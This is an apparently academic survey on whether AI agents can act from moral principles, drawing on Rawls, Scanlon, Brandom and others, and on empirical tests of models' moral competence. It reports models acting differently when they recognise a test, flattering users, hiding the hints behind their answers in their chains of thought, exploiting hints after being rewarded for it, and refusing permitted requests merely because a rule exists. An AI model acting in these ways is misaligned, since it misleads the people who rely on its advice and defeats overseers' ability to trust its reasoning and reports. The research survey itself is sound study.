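1. Rawls contrasts citizens who act from principles of justice with citizens who comply only while it suits them.
2. What makes strategic compliance inadequate is its fragility, since it would end if the balance of power shifted. How complying feels has nothing to do with it.
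3. So acting from the principles is a matter of following them robustly, including when defection would pay.
4. Various mechanisms could make a system robust in this way without giving it any experiences. They include training, a written constitution, and a monitor that intercepts bad actions.
5. So acting from principles of justice does not require sentience.

Semler points out that most theories define a desire by what it does, so on those theories moral motivation can involve desire without involving feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite their philosophical disagreements, so he could not include in it the theory that desire requires feeling.

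They do not think current AI agents have either power in the required sense. They doubt that a bare language model ever will, partly because someone with these powers exercises them over a whole life, and a conversation may last a few minutes. An agent with memory and stable commitments would be a better candidate, but they expect developers would have to build one deliberately.

They also propose testing robustness by placing a system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority in a simulated democratic process, to see whether it applies the same principles in both positions. Suppose the residents of a building vote on whether to make the smaller of two groups pay for everyone's repairs, and a system in the smaller group opposes this as unfair in 95% of trials. If it still opposes the proposal in 90% of trials when it belongs to the larger group, its principle seems robust. If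 the figure falls to 20%, it was probably using the principle to protect itself.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system may recognise a test and behave differently. Another problem is that telling a chatbot it belongs to the larger group doesn't give it any repairs to pay for, so it may lose nothing by being fair. The test would be more convincing if the outcome affected a goal the system was already pursuing, such as completing its repairs on time.

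### Can a filter make a system act from principle?

The monitor in the fourth step creates a problem for the third. Suppose the repair agent tries to open the tenant's door whenever it is behind schedule, but a separate program blocks any attempt without a record of notice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe such a monitor as internal to the system, so the system as a whole keeps the door shut no matter how much it would gain by opening it. But a bank's time lock also stays shut whatever a robber offers, without acting from any principle about property.

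A landlord who is tempted to walk in may stop himself because he respects his tenant's privacy, and he then acts from principle despite the temptation. The filter can be defended as a similar kind of self-control if its monitor resembles that respect. A monitor that only checks the records does not resemble it. A monitor that could distinguish a burst pipe from a pretended emergency, and detect the tenant's agreement however she expressed it, would itself track reasons. Both monitors make the system robust against temptation, so robustness does not distinguish them.

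Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that the system must robustly follow the *principle*, not merely keep the door shut. The simple filter fails this stricter test when a pipe bursts, but Block's table of stored answers would pass it. So the principle must also affect the action through a process that draws on what the principle requires. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar seem to accept something like this, because they hope that inspecting a model's internals might show whether principles of justice motivate its actions. If robust compliance were all that mattered, they would not need to look for this motivation.

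None of this implies that the parties must be sentient. The simple filter is not sensitive to the point of the agreement, and giving it feelings would not change that. Their argument that Rawls's parties need not be conscious can therefore still hold, even though its third step sets too weak a requirement.

It also matters to the tenant who controls the filter. If the company can switch it off, the agent's robustness depends on the company, which is the party whose commitment she needs.

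### Commitments and the people who keep score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom explains reasons in terms of what speakers owe one another. He treats an assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, which others may challenge, and she loses her entitlement to it if she can't defend it. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

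Speakers are also committed to what follows from their claims, whether they notice it or not. If the agent tells the tenant that nobody will enter without a day's notice, it is committed to the claim that the plumber won't come in this afternoon. If it has already booked him for three o'clock, the tenant can point out the conflict, and the agent must cancel the visit, withdraw its assurance or explain why this visit is an exception.

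Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to three answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave in November 2025. The first question was whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favoured regulation, arguing that adults should be free to choose, that such companions can give real comfort, and that the risks are manageable. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using morally stronger terms that included "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called for stricter regulation but still opposed a ban, comparing the case to social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that the model did not revise its premise about free choice, even though manipulation should have cast doubt on it.

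For the third answer, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model wrote that this conflicted with its earlier claim about comfort and that prohibition would become easier to defend. But it treated the evidence as hypothetical and never wrote that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how one ought to revise a view without clearly revising its own.

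The test is weak evidence because it is a single conversation, as Muhammad admits, and the model's hedging may have been correct. Someone who hears of studies that may not exist can reasonably say what would follow if they did, without withdrawing anything. A clearer test would use an incompatibility that the model could not treat as hypothetical, such as a conflict between two promises it had made to the tenant.

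Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would have answered much the same way. He replies that people belong to a practice in which others can remind them of what they said and treat their corrections as binding from then on. That seems right, but it shifts the argument from the model's answers to its social position. A reply to the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* makes the related point that language models can't make amends or bear penalties.

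In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) bases a theory on social position, arguing that people do all the scorekeeping when they talk to a language model. They decide whether an output is correct, they alone are accountable for acting on it, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up. In Fenoglio's view, more capable models would not change this, because undertaking a commitment means occupying a place in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and no behaviour by itself can show that a system occupies such a place.

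On this view the reason-tracker is no closer to being a party than the cue-follower, since neither has the required place in the practice. The view describes current institutions fairly well. If the agent lets a plumber in without notice, the tenant will complain to the company. But a practice can wrongly refuse someone a place. The law in *Huckleberry Finn* gives Jim almost no standing to demand reasons from anyone, and this is no evidence that he lacks the capacities that should have earned him that standing. Fenoglio could answer that Jim does exchange reasons with Huck and others, whatever the law says. But a language model also exchanges what look like reasons with its users, so Fenoglio would have to explain why Jim's exchanges count and the model's don't. The obvious explanation is what Jim can do and what he cares about.

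Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place. If they could, the institutions' designers would need to know which systems were fit for such a place, and the theory provides no way to determine this.

### Commitment under changing limits

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) offers a test that does not depend on social position. He accepts that a commitment is more than a disposition to comply. Someone can violate a norm and still be committed to it, as long as she is prepared to accept criticism and try to do better. He looks for a capacity that engineers could measure and that is necessary and sufficient for such a commitment.

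In his proposal, a strategy is resource-rational for a system if no other strategy available to it, given its limitations, would serve a given goal better. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal if it stays resource-rational when someone changes its limitations. Such a system switches strategies when its old one is no longer the best, whether because the task has become harder or because the system now has more memory or better information.

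The strength of a commitment depends on which conditions defeat it. One vegan eats meat when she is hungry and nothing else is available, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if the conditions that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. Some commitments therefore can't be ranked against each other, such as those of a vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to politeness.

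The proposal also distinguishes between two people who would both eat meat on the island. One thinks it's wrong but can't resist, while the other thinks the norm has an exception for survival. If a drug gave both more willpower, the first might stop, but the second would keep eating meat. The same method could show whether an agent that enters during an emergency has abandoned the agreement or is following an exception to it.

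This improves on robustness alone, because the simple filter fails the test. If the system that records notice breaks down, the filter blocks either every visit or none. An agent committed to the agreement would telephone the tenant, and would correct its procedure after she pointed out a mistake.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks current language models have "genuine, if bounded" commitments that are unlike ours. He reports that the older GPT-3 would often agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, while GPT-4 did not. This is weak evidence because it compares two models, whereas a meta-reflective capacity belongs to a single system that changes its strategy as conditions change. GPT-4 might simply have had a stronger disposition to get sums right. He also describes image generators that apologise for putting an elephant in a room that should have none, then draw another elephant. Such failures to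 learn from correction show a severe limit on whatever commitment the system has.

Whether the capacity is sufficient is a harder question. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with a meta-reflective capacity towards winning at chess has a normative commitment to winning. A chess program that searches efficiently under any time limit would then have that commitment, but it is hard to believe that the program accepts criticism for losing. The test measures how resourcefully a system pursues a goal set by an experimenter. A party to a moral contract must also recognise that other people are entitled to hold it to the goal.

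### A program that computes contractualist verdicts

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, show how much a system can do without any such recognition. They designed a formal procedure that applies Scanlon's test to the decisions of household robots and similar devices. It builds an argument from each affected person's reasons and decides by the strongest objection. It never adds up different people's objections, because Scanlon requires each objection to concern a principle's effect on a single person. He also requires that anyone in that person's position could make the same objection.

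In their example, a device knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another, perhaps the smoker's partner. The procedure gives a weight of 3 to the smoker's privacy and 2 to the partner's autonomy, which the information would serve. Any reason with a weight of at least 2 counts, so both do. They support opposite verdicts, and the device keeps the secret because privacy outweighs autonomy. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, another rule would have cancelled the privacy argument, leaving only the argument for telling the partner.

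Within this small domain, the procedure tracks reasons very well. Its verdict depends on privacy and consent, and we can see exactly how each contributes. Yet it would be strange to call it a party to the contract. It works out which objections other people could raise, but it has no ends that an agreement could advance and no concern to justify its own conduct. If a designer lowered the weight of the smoker's privacy to 1, the procedure would drop that reason and disclose the secret, without objecting to the new weight.

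Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context, and acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by misstating their preferences. A language model agent could use such a procedure to decide when to open the tenant's door. Its verdicts might be exactly those Scanlon's theory supports, but whether the agent was a party to the moral contract would still depend on why it followed them. The following table compares what the theories require with what a system like the reason-tracker offers.

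| Theory | What a party needs | Does reasons-tracking meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | A stable, detectable disposition to keep agreements, and something to gain from them | Yes, if the system acts on what it tracks and has ends of its own |
| Scanlon | Judgment-sensitive attitudes and a concern to act in ways others could not reasonably reject | Only if it extends to other people's objections and governs the system's own conduct |
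| Rawls | Action from principles of justice, and a conception of one's own good | Partly; it can supply the sensitivity that a filter lacks, but not a conception of the good |
| Brandom | Commitments that the speaker must defend, repair or withdraw | Not by itself; the system must also treat its past claims as binding |
| Fenoglio | A place in a practice whose members hold one another accountable | No, however good the tracking |
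| Fleig-Goldstein | The best available pursuit of a norm as the system's limits change | Only if the system also adapts to obstacles and learns from correction |

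## Testing behaviour by changing the reasons

A system that has only learned what good moral answers look like will still often give them, so counting its good answers can't show whether it responded to the reasons behind them. Julia Haas and her colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a February 2026 *Nature* paper. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

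As co-author Joshua May explained to his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), the paper's main distinction is between producing appropriate answers (moral performance) and producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). Competence in this sense is close to what a functionalist means by being moved by a reason. Haas and her colleagues argue that showing competence requires both confirmatory and adversarial tests. A confirmatory test checks that a model gives the right answer where a competent judge would. An adversarial test uses a case in which a competent judge and an imitator would probably answer differently.

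One of their designs uses situations that rarely appear in training text, such as a man donating sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. As Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* explains, this looks like incest, but the moral considerations are different, so a model that condemns it may only be reacting to words it associates with a taboo. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, turn the example into a contrasting pair. In one version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic and everyone consents. The family relationships are identical, so a model that responds only to them would give the same verdict on both.

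Haas and her colleagues also propose changing one detail of a scenario at a time. Some changes should alter the model's verdict, such as adding that a lie to one's spouse was part of planning a surprise party, while others should not, such as moving the lie from a Monday to a Tuesday. They recommend repeating each scenario in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple choice.

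They also want the tests to allow for moral differences between cultures. These differences are a serious obstacle to judging whether a model's verdicts are right, but a smaller one to finding out what the verdicts depend on. We can measure how much the tenant's consent affects a model's answer without first agreeing on how much privacy is worth.

### Four versions of the landlord's message

Suppose researchers send four versions of the landlord's message to the three systems, many times each. The first is the original. The second keeps his wording, including "without notice", but adds that the tenant has texted him to let himself in. The third states the original facts in new words. In the fourth, the landlord makes clear that he hopes for a yes. The table gives invented figures for the probability that each system answers "no", with the drop from the original in brackets.

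| Version | Reason-tracker | Cue-follower | Approval-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tenant has consented, wording kept | 0.10 (0.85) | 0.93 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.83) |
| Same facts, new wording | 0.94 (0.01) | 0.20 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.01) |
| Asker wants a yes | 0.92 (0.03) | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.75) |

Adding the tenant's consent removes the reason for refusing, but the cue-follower still refuses almost every time, which distinguishes it from the other two systems. The change doesn't distinguish those two from each other, because a landlord who mentions an invitation usually also sounds as if he expects a yes. The new sentence therefore changes both the tenant's interest and the landlord's apparent wishes.

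Rewording the message confirms the diagnosis of the cue-follower but still doesn't identify the approval-seeker. Researchers can identify it only with the version in which the landlord openly hopes for a yes. Without that version, they would have concluded that the approval-seeker responds to the tenant's interest.

Small drops are hard to interpret. If the researchers send each version 100 times, chance will typically move the difference between two figures this high by about three percentage points. The reason-tracker's drop of 0.03 might be noise or a slight tendency to please. It would take roughly a thousand trials of each version to tell which.

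Most published evaluations are better at confirming good answers than at exposing imitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard such as the majority view of human volunteers. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Sixty-six used a fixed set of test cases, which later models may have seen in training. Almost all the papers also used scenarios with the irrelevant details already removed. A cue-follower that had learned the right phrases could do well on many of these tests.

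### Changes that should not matter

Real models have sometimes behaved like the cue-follower. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". No moral consideration could explain this sensitivity. The paper concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

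*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test, which used 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict. Four models from 2024 or early 2025 then judged every version.

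Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is mostly noise, because the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, but this could have causes other than surface cues. A third-person retelling no longer seems to come from someone waiting for the verdict, so the flips could come from a tendency to please the writer. They could also be partly reasonable, since a sensible reader trusts a neutral report more than one side's account of a quarrel.

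The flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, where a model's answers already varied between runs. A person who is almost undecided may also change her mind for a trivial reason, so a flip in an ambiguous case is weaker evidence against a model than a flip in the landlord's case, where the tenant either has agreed or hasn't.

The instructions made the biggest difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared, whether the explanation came before or after the verdict, and whether the model received any instructions. Where the instructions set a format for the answer, verdicts from different arrangements agreed only 67.6% of the time. All three arrangements agreed in only 35.7% of cases. Labelling may explain some of the disagreement in the 35.7% figure, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, and two human annotators agreed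 on only 66.1% of the replies they sorted. The 67.6% figure doesn't have this problem, and it still means that a large share of verdicts, about a third, depended on the layout of the question.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites two more results of this kind. Cheung and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) reported that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

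A bias can be harder to detect than sensitivity to labels, because the biased answer may happen to be correct. For instance, a system inclined to say "no" would correctly tell the landlord not to enter. Researchers would have to reverse the question, so that the correct answer was "yes", to detect the bias.

### Finding the reason in a crowded story

The landlord's message consists almost entirely of relevant facts, but in ordinary life, someone has to notice that a fact matters before it can influence a decision. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability, which they call moral sensitivity, in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and a group of non-experts to list the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, connect them with reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other people then compared the answers in pairs without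 knowing which came from models.

Their analysis gives each system a score β relative to the human answers, such that

P(judges prefer the system's answer to the human one) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

A score of zero means that judges are equally likely to prefer either answer. In the first experiment, which used twelve scenarios from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features. The second experiment used twelve new scenarios that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words such as "steal". Three of the models did significantly worse than the humans at identifying relevant features in these scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means that judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time, down from 53%. The models did about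 as well as the humans at connecting features with reasons and reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers also did about as well as the non-experts on those two tasks, and no better on the others.

We would expect this pattern if models can discuss a reason once someone has pointed it out but are worse at noticing it. However, the second set of scenarios was both noisier and less familiar than the first, so we can't tell which change caused the decline. The differences are also modest, and twelve scenarios is a very small sample.

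A larger study from the same laboratory suggests otherwise. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes its method, which checks whether a model lists the same relevant features of a scenario after changes that shouldn't matter morally. The study doesn't have another model mark the list, because that would assume the competence being tested. Lazar reports the results for 1,000 generated scenarios in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. Irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript and deliberate distractions made little difference to the features that capable models identified, but they badly confused a very small model. He thinks moral sensitivity to short written scenarios may be more or less solved, but says the test may be too easy.

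Comparing a model with itself can also miss consistent errors, since a model that overlooked the tenant's privacy in both versions of a story would look perfectly stable. Even if models notice the right features despite distractions, Shaw's result suggests that distractions can still shift their judgements. A model may therefore notice a consideration without giving it the right influence, just as Fischer and Ravizza's smoker is more receptive to reasons than reactive to them. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different scenarios and measures.

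### Knowing the considerations and the arguments

Zhu and Lazar argue that another pessimistic result came from how researchers asked the question. MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas, scores a model's free-form analysis against a checklist a philosopher wrote for the case. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 68% and 72% of the weighted points. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had. Those checklists covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points and included many considerations the philosophers had left out.

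This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a case, but much weaker evidence that those considerations would influence their verdicts. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2% of the human points with its checklists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its free-form analyses scored far lower. A checklist can mention everything that might matter, and a longer one is more likely to include any given point. The approval-seeker could write an excellent checklist about landlords and tenants, with privacy at the top, and still tell an impatient landlord to go in.

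Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested reasoning rather than verdicts or lists. They extracted arguments from three encyclopedia articles about ethical theories, then gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. They scored the answers by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

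where precision is the share of a model's claims that belong to the argument and recall is the share of the argument's claims that the model found. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

Follow-up experiments suggest that the models were better than this. Many had listed too many claims. When the question gave the number of premises, Claude Opus 4.5's score on that task rose from 0.510 to 0.662, and other models improved by similar amounts. But when Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most models found the conclusion about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these standard arguments. A model can therefore complete a famous argument from memory without working out what follows from the premises, so the facsimile problem applies to arguments as well as verdicts.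 The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, and its automated marker agreed only moderately with a human one.

### Checking the weight of a reason

Reasons vary in strength, so a system that responds to them should also change its answers in the right order. Imagine seven versions of the landlord's message, running from a slow drip to water pouring through the ceiling, with no word from the tenant in any of them. Let wₖ be the probability that a system advises entering in version k. If it gives the leak its proper weight, we should find that

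w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ w₇.

This condition, called monotonicity, doesn't specify how bad a leak must be before the landlord may go in, so people who disagree about that can still use the test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also recommends measuring moral competence before deciding which values a model should have, and measuring it by structural conditions rather than by comparison with humans.

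Lazar reports an experiment of this kind he ran with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven statements in which a feature that makes an outcome better or worse gradually increases. Models then chose between each statement and each of thirty unrelated ones, twenty times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. The best models scored 70% to 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model, GLM 4.5 Base.

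The models fell short even though, when asked directly to compare two statements from the same ladder, they gave the expected order about 97% of the time. A landlord's adviser might similarly agree that a burst pipe is more urgent than a dripping tap, yet recommend waiting more often for the burst pipe. But chance could produce some of these failures. With only twenty trials, an observed rate near one half has a standard error of about eleven percentage points, so even a perfectly coherent system would sometimes seem to rank two neighbouring steps in the wrong order. The models also chose between rather arbitrary statements, not actions, so the results are weak evidence of what advice a model would give.

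### Telling people what they want to hear

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it is too eager for approval. The simplest way to measure sycophancy in moral cases is to collect posts whose authors a forum judged to be in the wrong, then count how often a model sides with the author. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this with 2,000 posts. The method can mislead, because a model may side with an author for good reasons that the forum missed.

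Comparing a model with itself removes that problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess posts independently and also to reply to the people who wrote them. The replies were systematically more agreeable or more evasive than the assessments. For posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, models that partly agreed in their assessments often endorsed the post fully or took no position in their replies. Tact might explain some of this difference, but not the full endorsements, which drop the disagreement instead of expressing it gently.

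An even better method is to have each side of a dispute describe it to the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models affirmed both of two conflicting perspectives in nearly half of the Am I the Asshole? cases. If a model tells the landlord that he was entitled to walk in and tells the tenant that the landlord wasn't, a fact about the visit can't explain the difference, because only the identity of the asker has changed.

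The same tendency can appear when a user disagrees with a model's answer. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that judge pictures, counts how often a user's disagreement changes a model's verdict from right to wrong and how often from wrong to right. If the model were only sampling its answer again, the two counts should be about equal, so more changes from right to wrong would suggest that the disagreement itself makes the verdicts worse.

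Models don't always adopt the view the asker seems to hold, though. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to some posts, and this often made models more likely to blame the writer. If the models had only been seeking approval, they would have blamed the writer less. They may have treated the sentence as a sign of defensiveness, which could be a reason for suspicion, or they may have learned that in stories, people who protest their innocence are usually guilty.

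*Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests that one small open model, SmolLM3 3B, acquired most of its approving manner by copying examples of helpful replies, before it was trained on preferences. On posts whose authors the forum had condemned, the model's replies validated the author 4.7% of the time just before its developers trained it on sample conversations, and 62.0% of the time afterwards. Training on preferences then reduced the figure to 52.1%. For this model at least, the measurements count against the explanation that training on human rankings causes sycophancy because people may rank agreeable answers more highly.

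### Training on explained principles

A developer who wants a model to respond to reasons might include the reasons in its training. The model would learn from an explanation of why a landlord should respect his tenant's privacy, as well as from examples of good advice to landlords. Anthropic has written a long document of principles for its Claude models. Lazar thinks Anthropic's approach relies much more on open-ended moral reasoning than OpenAI's, which he considers more legalistic.

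Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali ran an experiment that bears on this difference. They wrote requests for help in getting round a rule. In some, the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, or the situation justified an exception, and helping would harm nobody. In the control cases, it was right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, and xAI's Grok was willing to help in nearly all of them, so whether the rule deserved obedience made little difference to how either responded. The GPT models' refusals resemble the cue-follower's, except that the cue is the existence of a rule instead of the phrase "without notice". Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished better between the cases.

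Claude's result fits the idea that explained principles help, but Gemini's complicates that interpretation. Google has not published its method, and Lazar has the impression that it focuses less on moral reasoning than Anthropic's does. Models from different companies also differ in data, size and many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of explanations. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same examples, add the explanations for only one copy, and test both on new cases.

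Suppose the examples were all about landlords entering flats, and only the copy trained with explanations advised a landlord against reading his tenant's post. The explanations would then have changed which cases the model treats as alike. The model could not be relying on the phrase "without notice", since a question about post needn't include it. But it might have learned a broader cue, such as anything people usually call private, or that its developers approve of protecting privacy.

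The new cases should therefore include some in which the principle favours the less protective answer. If the tenant is in hospital and asks the landlord to open a letter and read it to her over the phone, her control over her own affairs is a reason for him to do it. A model that had understood the point of the explanation would say he should open the letter, while one that had only become more protective would say no.

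Two results suggest that practice in moral reasoning may not generalise as far as developers hope. In *Incoherent Values?*, the ladder experiment, models were more coherent about topics close to their alignment training than about more remote ones. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a stable character only near the training examples, but he hasn't yet tested this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training models on moral arguments, with the models providing their own rewards, made them decisive but pliable. It counts a verdict as consistent if it stays the same when the options are reordered, and tests separately whether the verdict can withstand the user's own premises. A model could become more consistent in this sense and still accept an insistent landlord's definition of the problem.

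### What passing the tests leaves open

Good results are less impressive when the test cases resemble a model's training text. To reduce this risk, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025, but a new post about a wedding or a noisy neighbour may still closely resemble thousands of old ones. Models may also behave differently when they infer that they are being tested.

A long run of correct answers can show that a system is reliable on one kind of case, but not what produced the answers. If a system gives the right answer in 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases of that kind, since a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect run. This helps anyone deciding whether to rely on the system's advice, but it applies only to the kind of case the researchers sampled.

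Any finite set of results is compatible with several mechanisms. A model that passes every test so far, including the hospital letter, might be responding to the tenant's interest or to what thoughtful people would say about her interest. To tell which, researchers would need a case in which thoughtful people would misjudge what is good for her but the researchers would not. Further tests can rule out particular explanations, such as dependence on a phrase or on the asker's mood. Some alternatives will always remain, but they will usually be more complicated and less likely.

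We have only finite evidence about other people too, and we still feel confident that some of our friends keep promises because they promised. Part of our confidence comes from assuming that their minds work roughly as ours do, which rules out most of the strange alternative explanations before we observe anything. We can't assume this about a language model, so the same record of good answers leaves more explanations open for a model than for a friend.

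## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided

We can also ask a friend why she kept her promise, and we usually believe her. A language model will explain its answers if asked, and one that writes a chain of thought gives its reasons before anyone asks. These accounts could rule out many of the explanations that fit a record of good answers, but only if the accounts are true. A stated reason or chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the answer.

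An unfaithful account is often a post hoc rationalisation, a justification written for a verdict that something else had already decided. The approval-seeker's sentence about privacy is an example. If the approval-seeker wrote a chain of thought, it might discuss the tenant's interests at length before giving the landlord the "no" he seemed to want.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a chain of thought must do to explain an answer. Its steps must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on them rather than on some hidden factor. The chain must also include every important cause, though it needn't describe every computation. The paper adds that the reasoning should be sound, but a model that reasons badly could still describe its bad reasoning accurately.

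Researchers use three main tests. In a hint test, they add a suggestion to the question, such as the landlord's remark that his letting agent thinks he can go in. If the answer changes to match, a faithful chain of thought should mention the suggestion. In an editing test, they cut the chain short, insert an error or paraphrase it. If the answer never changes, the chain probably had little effect on the answer. In a prediction test, they check whether the explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers in other cases. If the stated reason for a refusal is that the tenant hadn't agreed, the reader should be able to predict that her agreement would change the answer.

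A chain of thought can help cause an answer and still be unfaithful. Suppose the landlord's impatience leads a model to write that a dripping tap is an emergency, and this sentence then leads it to say yes. Editing the sentence would change the answer, so the chain helped cause it. But the chain is unfaithful because it leaves out the impatience.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

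In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models with six kinds of hint and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

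Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer. The measure of faithfulness is

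F = (switches whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all switches).

Overall, F was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and the professor in 53.9%, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the gap reflects more explicit hints, a possible change in the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether each chain relied on the hint. For the professor hint, this gave a rate of 53.9%, while a second method, which began by searching for key phrases, gave 97.3%. Presumably many chains mentioned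 the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the switches may have had some other cause. In those cases, a chain that left out the hint would have been accurate. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But chance switches are unlikely to explain why models acknowledged some hints more than twice as often as others.

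A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the chains of thought with the final answers. Among 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, a keyword related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in a final answer. Keyword searches miss paraphrases and count ordinary uses of words such as "consistent". Even so, a landlord who reads only the final answer could easily miss a cause that the model had written in its chain of thought.

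### What the written steps contribute

Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased Claude models' chains of thought. They found that the chain's influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, link this variation to difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Sometimes the model ignored or corrected the error and still reached the right answer, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer, as the table shows.

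| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
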